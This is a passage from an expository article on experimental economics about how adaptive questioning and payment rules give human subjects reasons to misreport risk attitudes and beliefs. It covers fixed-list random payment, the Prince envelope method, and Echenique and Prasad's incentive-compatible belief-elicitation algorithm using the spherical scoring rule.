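The subjects exaggerate by far more than one row, but the experimenter can still tell them all apart. The stakes also remain noticeable however fine the list is. A risk-neutral subject earns 6.25 cents more on average by stopping at 75 cents than by stopping truthfully at 50. So the structural idea can work on a price list with ordinary probabilities, and the extreme probabilities come from the way Echenique and Prasad prove their theorem.

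### What if the subject does not calculate?

The correction assumes that every subject finds her best stopping point, so it gives wrong estimates for those who don't. Under either of the two rules in the table, a risk-neutral subject who honestly stops at 50 cents gives the same answer as a strategic subject with s = 0.36, and the experimenter would classify her as strongly risk averse. If some subjects are honest and others strategic, the experimenter can't tell from an answer of 50 cents which kind of subject gave it.

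Even subjects who try to calculate their best answer have little reason to be exact, because nearby answers pay almost as much. Under the usual rule with 100 one-cent rows, the subject with s = 0.5 should go to $1, but she loses less than a tenth of a cent if she stops at 50 cents. Under the 1 - x rule, a risk-neutral subject who stops at 65 cents instead of 75 loses one cent on average, and the experimenter estimates her s at 0.64 instead of 1.

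Auction experiments offer a rare chance to check a structural correction against the true values. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, so bidders offer less than the object is worth to them, much as subjects on the stopping list hold out for more than the lottery is worth. In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortacsu (2003) took data from an experiment with MBA students, estimated the bidders' values from their bids alone, and compared the estimates with the values between $0 and $30 that the experimenters had assigned.

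When the model assumed risk-neutral bidders who could differ from one another, the estimated distribution of values was statistically indistinguishable from the true one in both the three-bidder and six-bidder auctions. The correction did much worse at measuring attitudes to risk. In two of the three sessions, the estimated risk-aversion coefficients were implausibly high and far from those that Bajari and Hortacsu calculated from the same bidders' known values. Repeated changes to the procedure didn't help. Flat payoffs may be part of the reason, since bidders in the three-person auctions lost an average of only 36 cents per auction by departing from the predicted bid.

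A price list should be an easier case than an auction. The experimenter announces the probabilities in a price list, whereas a bidder in an auction has to guess what the others will do, and the analyst has to estimate values and risk attitudes together. But a price list is meant to measure the quantity that was estimated poorly in the auctions, and a successful correction for a whole group's values does little to help someone who wants each subject's s.

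The subject must also understand the payment rule as the experimenter does. *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (Cason and Plott, 2014) describes a simple experiment that failed to measure a preference the experimenters already knew, because some subjects misunderstood the task, which was the random-price procedure that Karni and Safra criticised. Many subjects seemed to treat it as a first-price auction. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicates the results, though it remains disputed whether this particular confusion explains them. The 1 - x rule differs from the random-price procedure only in paying the amount the subject accepted instead of the amount drawn. A subject who misses that difference has good reason to answer truthfully, and correcting her answer as if it were strategic then produces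 a wrong estimate.

### What if the utility function is wrong?

When answers are truthful, the experimenter needs a utility function only to convert the certainty equivalent into s, so the certainty equivalent is right even if the function is wrong. She also needs the function to find the certainty equivalent when answers are strategic.

Suppose a subject stops at 63 cents on a fine list with p_t = 1/t. If her utility is x^s, her certainty equivalent is 18 cents. If her utility is exponential (proportional to 1 - e^(-ax)), another common choice, the same answer implies that a is about 2.4 and her certainty equivalent is 25 cents. Both functions fit the answer exactly, so the experimenter has to know in advance which one applies.

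There is reason to doubt that she does. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) tested whether expected utility, with parameters that vary across people as earlier studies suggest, could reproduce the certainty equivalents that subjects stated for two-prize lotteries. The stated values varied more than the theory could produce. Careless answering may explain some of that variation, but it is also a problem for the correction.

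A richer model would probably fit better. According to *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), a three-parameter version of prospect theory captures 95 percent of the predictable variation in average certainty equivalents across 25 lotteries. But a single stopping row cannot determine three parameters, and Echenique and Prasad's result requires that one certainty equivalent identify the whole utility function. Prospect theory also changes the strategic problem, because a subject who overweights small chances sees her chance of the sure amount shrink more slowly than it really does. Under the usual rule, she therefore waits longer than the formula predicts.

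The experimenter could ask about several lotteries and estimate the extra parameters from all the stopping rows together, though this requires more questions. She could also avoid the correction by paying for a choice drawn from a list fixed in advance. Subjects then do best by answering truthfully, and the certainty equivalent does not depend on any assumed utility function.

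## Paying for a choice drawn from a list fixed in advance

In a halving search, subjects have a reason to lie because their answers determine which choices the experimenter can pay for. The simplest solution is to list every choice that might count for payment before asking the first question. The experimenter still asks only a few questions and adapts them to the answers, but draws the paid choice from the complete list. The subject then receives whichever option her answers imply she would pick, even if nobody asked her about that choice.

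### Three questions and seven possible payments

The lottery again pays $8 with probability 3/8, which is worth $3 to a risk-neutral subject, and the sure amounts again run from $1 to $7. The subject answers the same three questions as before, but the experimenter now draws one row from all seven, each with a 1 in 7 chance.

If she answers truthfully, she takes $4, turns down $2 and takes $3. These answers imply that she would also turn down $1 and take $5, $6 or $7. Counting the lottery as $3, the seven rows are worth $3, $3, $3, $4, $5, $6 and $7 to her, which averages 31/7, or $4.43. If she answers as if her certainty equivalent were $5, she gets the lottery in the first four rows and the money in the other three, which averages 30/7, or $4.29. This lie, which previously raised her earnings by 40 percent, now lowers them by 14 cents on average.

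| Certainty equivalent she pretends to have | Average value, drawing from the three asked questions | Average value, drawing from all seven rows |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.33 | $4.00 |
| $2 | $3.00 | $4.29 |
| $3 (the truth) | $3.33 | $4.43 |
| $4 | $3.33 | $4.43 |
| $5 | $4.67 | $4.29 |
| $6 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| $7 | $4.33 | $3.57 |
| More than $7 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

She loses nothing by pretending that her certainty equivalent is $4, but only because she is indifferent between $3 and the lottery, so either answer to that question is honest.

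If she lies, she is still offered $6 and $5, but those rows were on the list anyway, and she would have received the money in them by telling the truth. Lying changes what she gets only in the rows where her pretended preference differs from her real one, and in those rows she gets the option she likes less. By monotonicity she therefore prefers to tell the truth, as long as every row has a chance of being drawn. This is random set selection, the class of payment rules that Azrieli, Chambers and Healy showed to be the only incentive-compatible ones under monotonicity. They also ban rewarding contradictory answers, but she cannot contradict herself here, because each of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no answers corresponds to a different range for the certainty equivalent.

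Paying for a choice drawn from a list fixed in advance requires no extra questions, and seven answers still determine the choices in all 99 rows. The method also works when a subject ranks a, b and c by naming the best object and then the better of the other two. The experimenter draws one of the three pairs and gives her the object she ranked higher. If her true order is a, b, c but she names b first and then a, she gets b instead of a when the draw is {a, b}, and the other two pairs are unaffected. With ten objects, nine such questions determine her choices in all 45 pairs.

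### From a random price to a random row

Healy describes the general solution as paying according to an equivalent experiment with fixed choices, and says the only use he knows of is in Krajbich (2011). The same logic underlies the random-price procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964, in which the subject gets the drawn price only if it is at least her stated value. Karni and Safra later criticised that procedure.

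If the possible prices are $1 to $7, stating a value of $3 has the same consequences as filling in all seven rows of the price list and having the experimenter draw one. A halving search followed by a draw from the full list is therefore the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure with a different way of finding the value. The subject makes three simple choices and never has to name a price, which may help because many of Cason and Plott's subjects misunderstood the original procedure.

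Fixing the list in advance removes only the problem that adaptive questions create. A subject who multiplies out the probabilities of the whole experiment and violates expected utility may still lie, as she might with an ordinary price list.

### Slips, small stakes and the budget

Because each answer now determines many choices, a single mistake can affect many of them. Suppose a risk-neutral subject compares a 25 percent chance of $1 with sure amounts from 1 to 99 cents, and the search starts at 50 cents. She means to take the money but clicks on the lottery, then answers every later question truthfully. The search ends with her certainty equivalent placed between 50 and 51 cents. The experimenter would therefore give her the lottery if any of the 25 rows from 26 to 50 cents were drawn, although she prefers the money in all of them. The mistake costs her 3.3 cents on average. On a full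 list, it would have affected only one row and cost her a quarter of a cent on average.

A subject's early answers affect her payment most because they settle the most rows. Her first answer settles 50 of the 99 rows whichever way she answers, her second settles 25 more, and her last settles only one. Someone who wrongly turns down 26 cents on that last question has a 1 in 99 chance of losing one cent, compared with 1 in 7 if the experimenter drew from the questions asked. Calford and Chakraborty's subjects made little effort when a correct answer was worth about 10 cents on average, so subjects are unlikely to think hard about a hundredth of a cent. However, a full list of 99 rows has equally weak incentives in each row and takes far longer to complete.

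To guard against mistakes, the experimenter can show the subject her switching point at the end and let her correct it before the draw. She still does best if her final list is truthful, but the experimenter must then use the corrected answers.

Paying for a choice drawn from a fixed list also costs the experimenter more. In the seven-row example, a truthful subject earns $4.43 on average instead of $3.33, because the draw includes the high-paying rows that the search skips. The experimenter can make those rows less likely to be drawn, as long as their probabilities don't depend on the subject's answers and stay above zero.

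### Iterative price lists

Andersen and colleagues studied the iterative list, one of the extensions of the price list that address its coarseness. The subject first fills in a table with large steps. A second table then divides the interval in which she switched into smaller steps. Two tables of nine rows can locate a certainty equivalent to within a cent, with 18 choices instead of 99.

Whether such a list removes the reason to lie depends on which amounts the experimenter can draw. If the experimenter draws one of the 18 rows the subject saw, a subject who values the 25 percent chance of $1 at 25 cents earns 39 cents on average by answering truthfully. If she instead claims to switch between 80 and 90 cents, the second table lists 81 to 89 cents, she accepts all of those amounts, and her average rises to 59 cents. The experimenter can remove this gain by drawing from all 99 amounts and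 using the two tables only to work out what she would choose.

One compromise is to draw a row from the first table and use the second table only if that row is the one where the subject first took the money. This leaves her a small reason to lie. If she is truthful, she first accepts at 30 cents, and if that row comes up, she gets either the lottery or an amount between 25 and 29 cents. If she instead accepts 20 cents in the first table and then turns down everything from 11 to 19 cents in the second, she gets 30 cents when the 30-cent row comes up and does no worse in any other row. She gains only 0.4 cents on average, but the experimenter records a certainty equivalent of about 20 cents instead of 25.

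### When a model has to complete the list

Even the basic fix assumes that the subject prefers more money to less and so switches only once. In richer experiments, a few answers logically determine little about her other choices. Ray, who proposed drawing the payment from the full list, asked 30 of 31,626 possible questions. For almost any choice drawn from such a list, the experimenter has to estimate the subject's parameters and use the model to choose for her.

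Such a rule can reward lying even though the list is fixed. Suppose the experimenter estimates s by asking only about the coin flip for $0 or $1, but pays for a choice between a 10 percent chance of $1 and a sure amount from 1 to 99 cents. The subject has square-root utility but, as prospect theory allows, treats a 10 percent chance as about 32 percent. She values the coin flip at 25 cents and the 10 percent chance at 10 cents. If she answers truthfully, the experimenter estimates that s = 0.5 and infers that she values the 10 percent chance at 0.1² dollars, or one cent. The experimenter therefore gives her the sure amount in every row, even when it is only 2 cents.

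If she instead pretends that the coin flip is worth 50 cents, the estimate becomes s = 1, and the model values the 10 percent chance at 10 cents, as she does. She now gets the lottery in the rows from 1 to 9 cents, which she prefers, and the other rows stay the same. Monotonicity therefore implies that she is better off lying, although it made truth the best policy when her answers settled every row. She gains less than half a cent on average, but her lie doubles the estimate of s.

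With a fixed list, the best a subject can achieve by lying is to get her preferred option in every row. A truthful subject already gets it wherever the model predicts her choice correctly, so the most she can gain by lying is the amount that the model's errors cost her when she is honest. For instance, if the model errs in 10 percent of the draws and each error costs her 20 cents, she can gain at most 2 cents on average. The quality of the incentives therefore depends on the model's accuracy, which the experimenter can check by testing how well it predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

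Even a correct model can lead to the wrong choice for a subject if the estimate is biased. For example, the method that Toubia developed with Evgeniou and colleagues pulls each person's parameters toward the group average. Suppose a similar method moves every certainty equivalent halfway toward an average of 40 cents. A subject who honestly reports 20 cents is treated as if she valued the coin flip at 30 cents, so she gets the flip in rows where she would rather have 21 to 29 cents. She could correct this by answering as if the flip were worthless, but she would have to know the average and the size of the adjustment, which few subjects could work out.

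Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, paid subjects according to their estimated preferences for a different reason. They wanted to know whether people can always say which of two gambles they prefer. More than 1,300 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was and $14 if it was not. Subjects could skip any comparison they felt unable to make, and skipped comparisons did not enter the estimate. The payment depended on the choice that the estimated preferences predicted in a question the subject never faced. Paying for the comparisons directly would have required a rule for the skipped ones. If the rule had been to pick a gamble at random, people who like to randomise might have skipped comparisons for that reason.

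Under this scheme, subjects could not influence which question was paid, but they still had a reason to lie wherever the estimates would mispredict their choice. Nielsen and Rigotti report evidence that subjects answered truthfully. In the main sample, 39 percent of subjects skipped at least one comparison, but only about 3 percent of all comparisons were skipped, so few people seem to have skipped them to save effort.

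They also found that when subjects faced the same comparisons without the option to skip, 95 percent reversed at least one strict preference they had stated. This is more worrying for anyone who fills in a long list from a few answers, because a halving search could base half of its list on one such answer.

### Paying in adaptive product surveys

Market researchers face the same problem in conjoint studies, which ask people to choose between products with different features and prices to estimate how much they value each feature. Researchers cannot easily offer every combination of features as a real product, so paying participants according to their estimated preferences is appealing. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues) compares the payment rules in use.

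Under a rule that Ding introduced in 2007, the researcher sets aside one real product, infers from the participant's answers what they would pay for it, and draws a random price as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Under RankOrder, a rule from 2010, the researcher has at least two real products and gives the participant the one that the estimates rank highest. If the researcher fixes the products and the range of prices beforehand, participants cannot influence what is on offer. Both rules depend on accurate estimates, and Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues warn that shortening the survey makes RankOrder more likely to select the wrong product. An adaptive survey that stops early to save time therefore also weakens the incentives it gives participants.

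The direct rule pays out one of the participant's actual choices, so it doesn't depend on any estimate. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues rate it as easy to understand as RankOrder and easier than the random-price rule. In three of their four studies, they applied it to a popular adaptive format. Participants configure an ideal product, mark similar products as acceptable or not, and then choose among the acceptable ones in a knockout tournament. The winning product can serve as the reward.

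Once the products in the tournament are fixed, a participant who always picks her favourite gets the best of them. But she loses nothing by answering carelessly when neither product on the screen could win. Her earlier answers also decide which products enter, so if the same features can appear at different prices, she might reject everything expensive to see more bargains. The direct rule therefore leaves participants a reason to lie in an adaptive survey, while the two indirect rules remove that reason but depend on the model.

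Another group of rules pays participants when the model correctly predicts their other choices. This rewards participants for being predictable, whether or not they are honest. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues advise against these rules in surveys that allow people to buy nothing, because a participant could defeat the rules by refusing every product.

### A choice in a sealed envelope

All these repairs work only if subjects believe that their answers cannot change the list. With seven rows, the experimenter can print the list in the instructions and let the subject roll a die at the end. This is harder when there are thousands of possible questions and the computer visibly reacts to every answer.

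In Prince, a method that Johnson and colleagues developed, each subject draws a sealed envelope before the experiment starts and keeps it until the end. The envelope contains one choice, with both options written out. The experimenter tells subjects that their answers are instructions for choosing between the options in the envelope, and that the answers cannot change those options.

Paying for a choice drawn from a list fixed in advance removes the reason to lie in the tradeoff method, where a subject could say $30 instead of $14 to put a larger prize into the next question. The larger prize still appears there, but it no longer affects what she can win. Suppose her envelope offers a coin flip for $20 or $2 and another for $10 or $6. By saying $30, she instructs the experimenter to give her the second flip, which is worth $8 to her, instead of the first, which is worth $11.

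Prince also works without a model. If the subject's answers don't settle the choice in her envelope, she opens it and chooses on the spot. In a test of the tradeoff method with 80 students, the experimenters paid nine of them, and in eight cases the earlier answers had already settled the choice. That proportion matters because if subjects always chose on the spot, their earlier answers wouldn't affect their pay, and they would have no reason to answer carefully.

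For the same reason, subjects must believe that the envelope could contain a choice like the one they are considering. Some chains of answers in the test led to very large prizes, so the experimenters put a prize of more than €3,000 in at least one envelope and told the subjects. Preparing envelopes that cover the likely questions takes work and requires some idea in advance of how people will answer.

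### Stopping at random

Copland (2022), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomic Theory*, proposes a payment rule that does not need a complete list of questions. After each answer, a lottery decides whether that choice counts. If it does, the subject receives what she chose and the experiment ends. Otherwise, she moves on to the next question knowing that none of her earlier choices will be paid, so she has no reason to hedge against them. In an experiment on charitable giving, Copland found that subjects under this rule answered more like people who faced a single question than subjects under ordinary random payment did.

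However, the argument for the rule assumes that subjects ignore later questions, and strategic answers in an adaptive experiment depend on those questions. In the halving search from $1 to $7, suppose each of the first two questions has a 1 in 3 chance of ending the experiment if reached, and the third always counts if reached. The three questions then have overall chances of 3/9, 2/9 and 4/9 of determining payment. A truthful subject expects $3.33, and one who answers as if her certainty equivalent were $5 expects $4.56. If the experimenter sets the chances so that each question is equally likely to count overall, the untruthful subject expects $4.67, the same as under ordinary random payment.

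Making the experiment more likely to stop early reduces the gain, but it also means collecting less data. To remove the gain for the subject who values the lottery at $3, the first question would again need about a 5 in 7 chance of counting, so about five in seven subjects would go home after a single answer.

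## Algorithms with a proved limit on the gain from lying

An experimenter who pays from a list of choices has to rely on a model when a few answers don't settle the whole list. Echenique and Prasad propose an alternative for complicated preferences. The experimenter pays for the subject's last choice, and picks the questions so that the subject gains almost nothing by lying to influence later ones. For some kinds of preferences, Echenique and Prasad prove how small this gain is and how many questions the method needs.

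### The general model

Each subject has a type θ, which may be one number, such as the exponent s, or many, such as the probabilities she assigns to several events. The distance d(θ, θ') measures how much two types differ. An outcome o is anything the experimenter could give her, and u(θ, o) is its utility to a subject of type θ. In each round, the experimenter shows two outcomes and the subject picks one. After T rounds, the experimenter records an estimate θ^h of her type and gives her the outcome she picked in the last round.

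A strategy specifies the subject's answer after every possible history of questions and answers. Echenique and Prasad consider only strategies whose answers always fit some type, so the subject can lie only by answering as another type would.

They define learning and incentive compatibility separately. A procedure learns to accuracy (ε, δ) if, for every type θ, truthful answers lead to an estimate with

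Pr[d(θ, θ^h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 - δ.

For incentive compatibility, let q_T be the outcome that a truthful subject picks in the last round, and q'_T the outcome she would pick under some other strategy. The procedure is incentive compatible up to (τ, ν) if, for every type and every strategy,

Pr[u(θ, q_T) ≥ u(θ, q'_T) - τ] ≥ 1 - ν

once the number of rounds is large enough. In words, lying gains her at most τ, except with probability ν. The cost of a procedure is the number of rounds that satisfies both definitions.

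The second definition compares the results of two separate runs rather than the expected payments. This makes it looser than it looks. If payments range from $0 to $1 and ν is 0.01, it permits an expected gain from lying of up to one cent on top of τ. It is also too strict when the experimenter ends by drawing a row from a fixed price list. One honest run may end with a high draw and another with a low one, so honest reporting fails the test even when compared with itself, although no lie raises the expected payment.

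### Letting every candidate compete

The simplest procedure that meets both definitions works through a list of candidate types. It needs a function b that assigns each type an outcome, such that a subject prefers b(θ') to b(θ'') exactly when θ' is closer than θ'' to her own type. Each subject therefore most prefers the outcome assigned to her own type.

The experimenter lists enough candidate types that every possible type is within ε of one of them. The first candidate's outcome starts as the winner. In each round, the subject chooses between the current winner and the next candidate's outcome, and her choice becomes the new winner. At the end, she receives the winning outcome, and the experimenter records the type it belongs to.

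Suppose the experimenter will split $10 between the subject and a charity, and wants to know which split she considers ideal. Her utility falls with the distance from that ideal, so b assigns each type its own ideal split. The candidate splits give the charity $1, $3, $5, $7 or $9, so every ideal is within $1 of a candidate. A subject whose ideal is to give $3.50 picks $3 over $1, and then $3 over each of the others, so the charity gets $3. If she falsely picks $5 over $3, the procedure eliminates the $3 split for good and the charity gets $5, which she likes less.

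Lying cannot help the participant, because the five possible results are fixed in advance and truthful answers give her the best of them. The pairwise questions in effect amount to one choice from that fixed menu. Some lies don't hurt her either. For example, someone whose ideal is $7 can pick $1 over $3, since either would later lose to $7. Such a lie doesn't affect the data, because the winner stays the same and the experimenter records only the winner.

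Linear preferences also fit. Suppose a subject values chocolate at $30 a kilo and coffee at $40 a kilo, whatever the quantities. The experimenter offers bundles of x kilos of chocolate and y kilos of coffee with x² + y² = 1, which lie on a quarter circle. Her favourite is 0.6 kilos of chocolate and 0.8 of coffee, worth $50 to her. Any other bundle is worth $50 times the cosine of the angle between it and her favourite, so of any two bundles she prefers the one closer to her favourite. The experimenter can infer the ratio of her two values from her favourite, but not their size.

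For preferences with curved indifference surfaces, Echenique and Prasad again let b(θ) be the subject's favourite point on the circle or, with more goods, on the sphere. Two types might now share a favourite, and their choices from the sphere might then not separate them. This cannot happen under a condition called hyperplane uniqueness, which requires that no two types have the same supporting hyperplane at any bundle. A supporting hyperplane is a flat surface that touches the subject's indifference surface at the bundle, and its slope gives the rates at which she would just be willing to trade one good for another. If two types had the same favourite on the sphere, the sphere's tangent plane at that point would be the supporting hyperplane for both, which would violate the condition.

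Echenique and Prasad's Theorem 1.1 states that, under this condition and with continuous, convex preferences, a search through a fine enough list always identifies the type to within ε and leaves no gain from lying. But they measure the distance between types by the distance between the types' favourite points, so two types with quite different parameters count as close if their favourites are almost the same.

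The search is also slow, because each question tests only one new candidate. Suppose the experimenter wants a subject's probabilities for n possible events to within 5 percentage points, for every event and combination of events. Comparing volumes shows that the list must contain at least 67 candidates for three events and more than 10 million for ten. Echenique and Prasad's upper bound, of order (n/ε)^n, grows even faster. If each yes-or-no answer could halve the list, 24 questions would be enough for 10 million candidates.

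### Why halving fails for beliefs

Echenique and Prasad find a much faster procedure for learning beliefs. The subject assigns probabilities α_1, ..., α_n, which add up to 1, to n possible states of the world, such as rain, snow and dry weather. An outcome is now a bet x that pays x_i if state i occurs. The subject is risk neutral, so she values x at α·x = α_1x_1 + ... + α_nx_n. The experimenter must be able to observe later which state occurred. The error of an estimate β is its total variation distance from α, which is half the sum of the differences |α_i - β_i|. This equals the largest error in the probability of any combination of states.

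An obvious method searches, one state at a time, for the sure amount that the subject values as much as a ticket paying $1 in that state. Binary search needs about log2(n/ε) questions per state, or n log2(n/ε) in all.

But if the experimenter pays for the last choice, subjects can easily exploit this method. Suppose the last search is about snow and runs from $1 to $7 like the earlier one, with a ticket that pays $8 if it snows. A subject who values the ticket at $3 and answers truthfully goes home with $3. If she instead turns down $4 and $6, the last offer is $7, and she takes it. Everyone who values the ticket at $6 or less gains from the same lie, so the experimenter can't infer their beliefs from their answers. Answers about the other states never affect payment. Searching the states in random order doesn't help, because a subject knows which state is last when she reaches it.

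### Scoring rules

A scoring rule avoids the problem of steering because the participant reports their whole belief at once. It sets the payment based on the probability they state and what actually happens. The rule is proper if stating one's true belief maximises the expected payment, and strictly proper if any other report gives a lower expected payment.

The quadratic scoring rule is the best-known example. A subject who states a probability q of rain receives 1 - (q - 1)² if it rains and 1 - q² if it doesn't. If her true probability is p, her expected payment is 1 - p(1 - p) - (q - p)², so stating q instead of p lowers it by (q - p)².

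Echenique and Prasad use the spherical rule. For a stated belief β it pays

b_i(β) = β_i / ‖β‖

if state i occurs, where ‖β‖ is the square root of β_1² + ... + β_n². Dividing by ‖β‖ puts every such bet on the unit sphere, as in the chocolate example. The expected payment is α·b(β) = ‖α‖ cos(α, β), where cos(α, β) is the cosine of the angle between the two beliefs. It is largest when the angle is zero, which happens only if β = α. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits the proof that the rule is strictly proper to Friedman (1983).

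Each rule pays up to $10. The table shows how much a risk-neutral subject loses on average if she believes the chance of rain is 30 percent but states a different chance.

| Stated chance of rain | Loss, spherical rule | Loss, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 35% | 3.0 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 40% | 12.7 cents | 10 cents |
| 50% | 54.5 cents | 40 cents |

Another smooth rule would not make the loss from small errors much larger. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), under such rules the loss from a report close to the truth generally grows roughly with the square of its distance from the truth. Halving a small error therefore divides the loss by about four.

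### The algorithm

In Echenique and Prasad's algorithm, the subject chooses between pairs of bets and never states a belief. Each bet has the payoffs that the spherical scoring rule would give for some belief the experimenter still considers possible.

1. The experimenter starts with the set H of all possible beliefs.
2. She draws a random direction v. The beliefs with v·α = 0 form a boundary, and if it doesn't pass through H, she draws again, because the answer would tell her nothing.
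3. She finds two beliefs in H whose spherical bets differ exactly in the direction v, and asks the subject to choose between these bets.
4. The answer shows on which side of the boundary the subject's belief lies, and she removes the other side from H.
5. After T rounds she records any belief left in H, and pays the bet that the subject chose in the last round.

With two states, rain and dry, we write each bet as (payment if rain, payment if dry). Suppose the subject thinks rain has a 30 percent chance and the first direction is (0.8, -0.6). The boundary is where 0.8α_1 = 0.6α_2, which holds at a 43 percent chance of rain. One suitable pair of bets is (0.96, 0.28), which the rule pays for stating a 77 percent chance of rain, and (0, 1), which it pays for stating that rain is impossible. Their difference is (0.96, -0.72), or 1.2 times the direction. The subject values the first bet at 0.3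 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.484 and the second at 0.7. She takes the second, so the experimenter infers that she puts the chance of rain below 43 percent.

Suppose the next direction is (0.96, -0.28), which puts the boundary at 23 percent. The experimenter can offer (0.54, 0.84), the bet for stating 39 percent, and (0, 1) again. These bets are worth about 0.752 and 0.7 to the subject, so she takes the first. Her chance of rain must therefore lie between 23 and 43 percent.

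If the experiment ended there, she would hold a bet worth 75.2 cents when the largest payment is $1. Her best possible spherical bet is the one that matches her belief, and it is worth √(0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.762, or 76.2 cents. So no strategy could have gained her more than one cent. If she had lied in the first round, all later bets would have come from beliefs with at least a 43 percent chance of rain, and the best of those bets, (0.6, 0.8), is worth only 74 cents to her.

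In a price list, a subject can get better offers by lying. Here, the later bets move toward whatever belief she pretends to have, but she most prefers bets that match her real belief.

### How small the gain is

The limit on the gain follows from the geometry of the sphere. The squared distance between two points on it is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the value of any spherical bet to a subject with belief α is

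α·b(β) = ‖α‖ × (1 - ½‖b(α) - b(β)‖²).

No bet can be worth more than ‖α‖. If all the beliefs left in H have bets within a distance λ of b(α), a truthful subject's last choice is worth at least ‖α‖ - ½λ², since ‖α‖ is at most 1. The most she could gain by any lie is therefore ½λ². Echenique and Prasad run the algorithm until, with high probability, λ is at most 2ε/n, which gives

gain ≤ ½ × (2ε/n)² = 2ε²/n².

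They also claim, correctly, that the same λ keeps the error of the estimate below ε, but their proof has a flaw. It assumes that two beliefs are never further apart than their bets, which is false near certainty. For example, the beliefs (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are 0.141 apart, but their bets are only 0.111 apart. Calculating the total variation distance directly, using the angle between the bets, gives the same bound without this assumption.

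Even if lying can gain a subject only a little, the estimate could be far off if that gain requires a large lie. Echenique and Prasad therefore also limit how large a profitable lie can be. If the experimenter aims for an error slightly below ε/3, any pretended belief whose bet is more than 2λ from the true belief's bet leads, with high probability, to a strictly worse payment than honesty. Pretended beliefs closer than that may still improve the payment, but they shift the estimate so little that it stays within ε of the truth.

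### How many questions it takes

Theorem 1.2 states that the number of questions is of order

n^(3/2) log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)).

The formula comes from learning theory, which measures a model's flexibility by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the number of questions in the longest questionnaire that the model can fit whatever the answers are. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, illustrate this with a theorist who picks the questions for an experiment on her own theory and a journal editor who suspects that no answers could have refuted it. If the questionnaire is longer than the theory's VC dimension, the editor can be sure that some answers would have refuted the theory.

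They show that the VC dimension of expected utility with unknown beliefs grows only in proportion to the number of states, so with ten states, 11 questions are enough to satisfy the editor. Choquet expected utility, in which a subject's probabilities need not add up, requires more than 250 questions for ten states and more than 180,000 for 20. In the max-min model, the subject considers several probability distributions and judges each bet by the worst of them. With three or more states, its VC dimension is infinite. These two flexible models describe people who avoid unknown odds, as most of Halevy's subjects did, and Theorem 1.2 doesn't apply to them.

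Economists had used such measures earlier for shopping data. Beigman and Vohra showed in 2006 that if a consumer's utility could be any function that rises with the quantities she buys, no algorithm can learn to predict her purchases from past ones, however much data it has. Economists must therefore restrict the possible utility functions further.

When questions arrive at random, a learner needs on the order of (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) answers, where d is the VC dimension and ε is now the share of future choices that the learner may predict wrongly (Chase and Prasad 2018, *Learning Time Dependent Choice*). A learner who can skip uninformative questions needs a number of answers that grows only with log(1/ε), provided the disagreement coefficient is finite. This coefficient compares how often the remaining candidates disagree about a random question with how often any one of them can be wrong.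 For random directions on the sphere, it is at most π√n. Multiplying this by a VC dimension of order n gives the n^(3/2) in the theorem.

Halving state by state takes on the order of n log(n/ε) questions, so incentive compatibility seems to multiply the number of questions by about √n log n. This factor includes √n, which is a power of n, although Echenique and Prasad call the difference subpolynomial. Ignoring constants, the factor is about 2 for three states, 7 for ten and 46 for a hundred.

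Some of these extra questions are needed because the directions are chosen at random. Chase and Prasad found, for models of patience, that even a naive learner that picks every question freely does much better than one that only filters random questions. The limit on the gain from lying requires only that the last pair of bets be close to the subject's belief, so the directions need not be random. With two states, the experimenter could halve the remaining range of angles with each question. In a long search, random cuts need about 40 percent more questions than halving.

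### Weak incentives, mistakes and attitudes to risk

For three states and ε = 0.05, the limit on the gain is 2 × 0.0025/9, or about 0.0006 of the largest payment. If that payment is $10, a subject can gain at most about half a cent by lying. The same bound applies to what she loses by carelessly choosing the wrong bet in the last round, because both bets are by then nearly as good as the best one.

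Early answers matter more, because a wrong one moves all the later bets away from the subject's belief. Even so, the incentive to be exact is weak. In the two-state example with a largest payment of $10, a subject who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent may behave as if it were 33 percent if she doesn't care about one cent, or 39 percent if she doesn't care about ten cents.

Honest mistakes do more damage than lies because the algorithm, like a halving search, permanently removes half of the remaining possibilities after each answer. If the subject with a 30 percent belief answers the first question wrongly, the experimenter discards everything below 43 percent. Later truthful answers then push the estimate toward 43 percent, and the result looks as precise as any other. With an error rate of 5 percent, about 40 percent of subjects would make at least one mistake in ten questions. Asking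 each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut this to about 7 percent, but would require up to three times as many questions. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes an approach by Bertsimas and O'Hair that needs fewer questions and keeps candidates that conflict with a limited number of past answers. They did not design it for strategic respondents.

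Risk aversion also makes the algorithm overestimate a subject's uncertainty. A subject with utility x^s prefers the spherical bet whose payments are proportional to α_i^(1/(2-s)). With s = 0.5 and a 30 percent belief, she would choose between nearby bets as if she were risk neutral and thought the chance was 36 percent. A common remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, and *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) calls this standard in recent work. It suits this algorithm because every spherical payment is already between 0 and 1. A subject who maximises expected utility then values each bet by her total chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk.

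This remedy still assumes that the prize is worth the same to her in every state. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that most work on eliciting beliefs leaves this assumption unstated. If the prize were worth twice as much to our subject on a rainy day, she would answer as if the chance of rain were 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46 percent.

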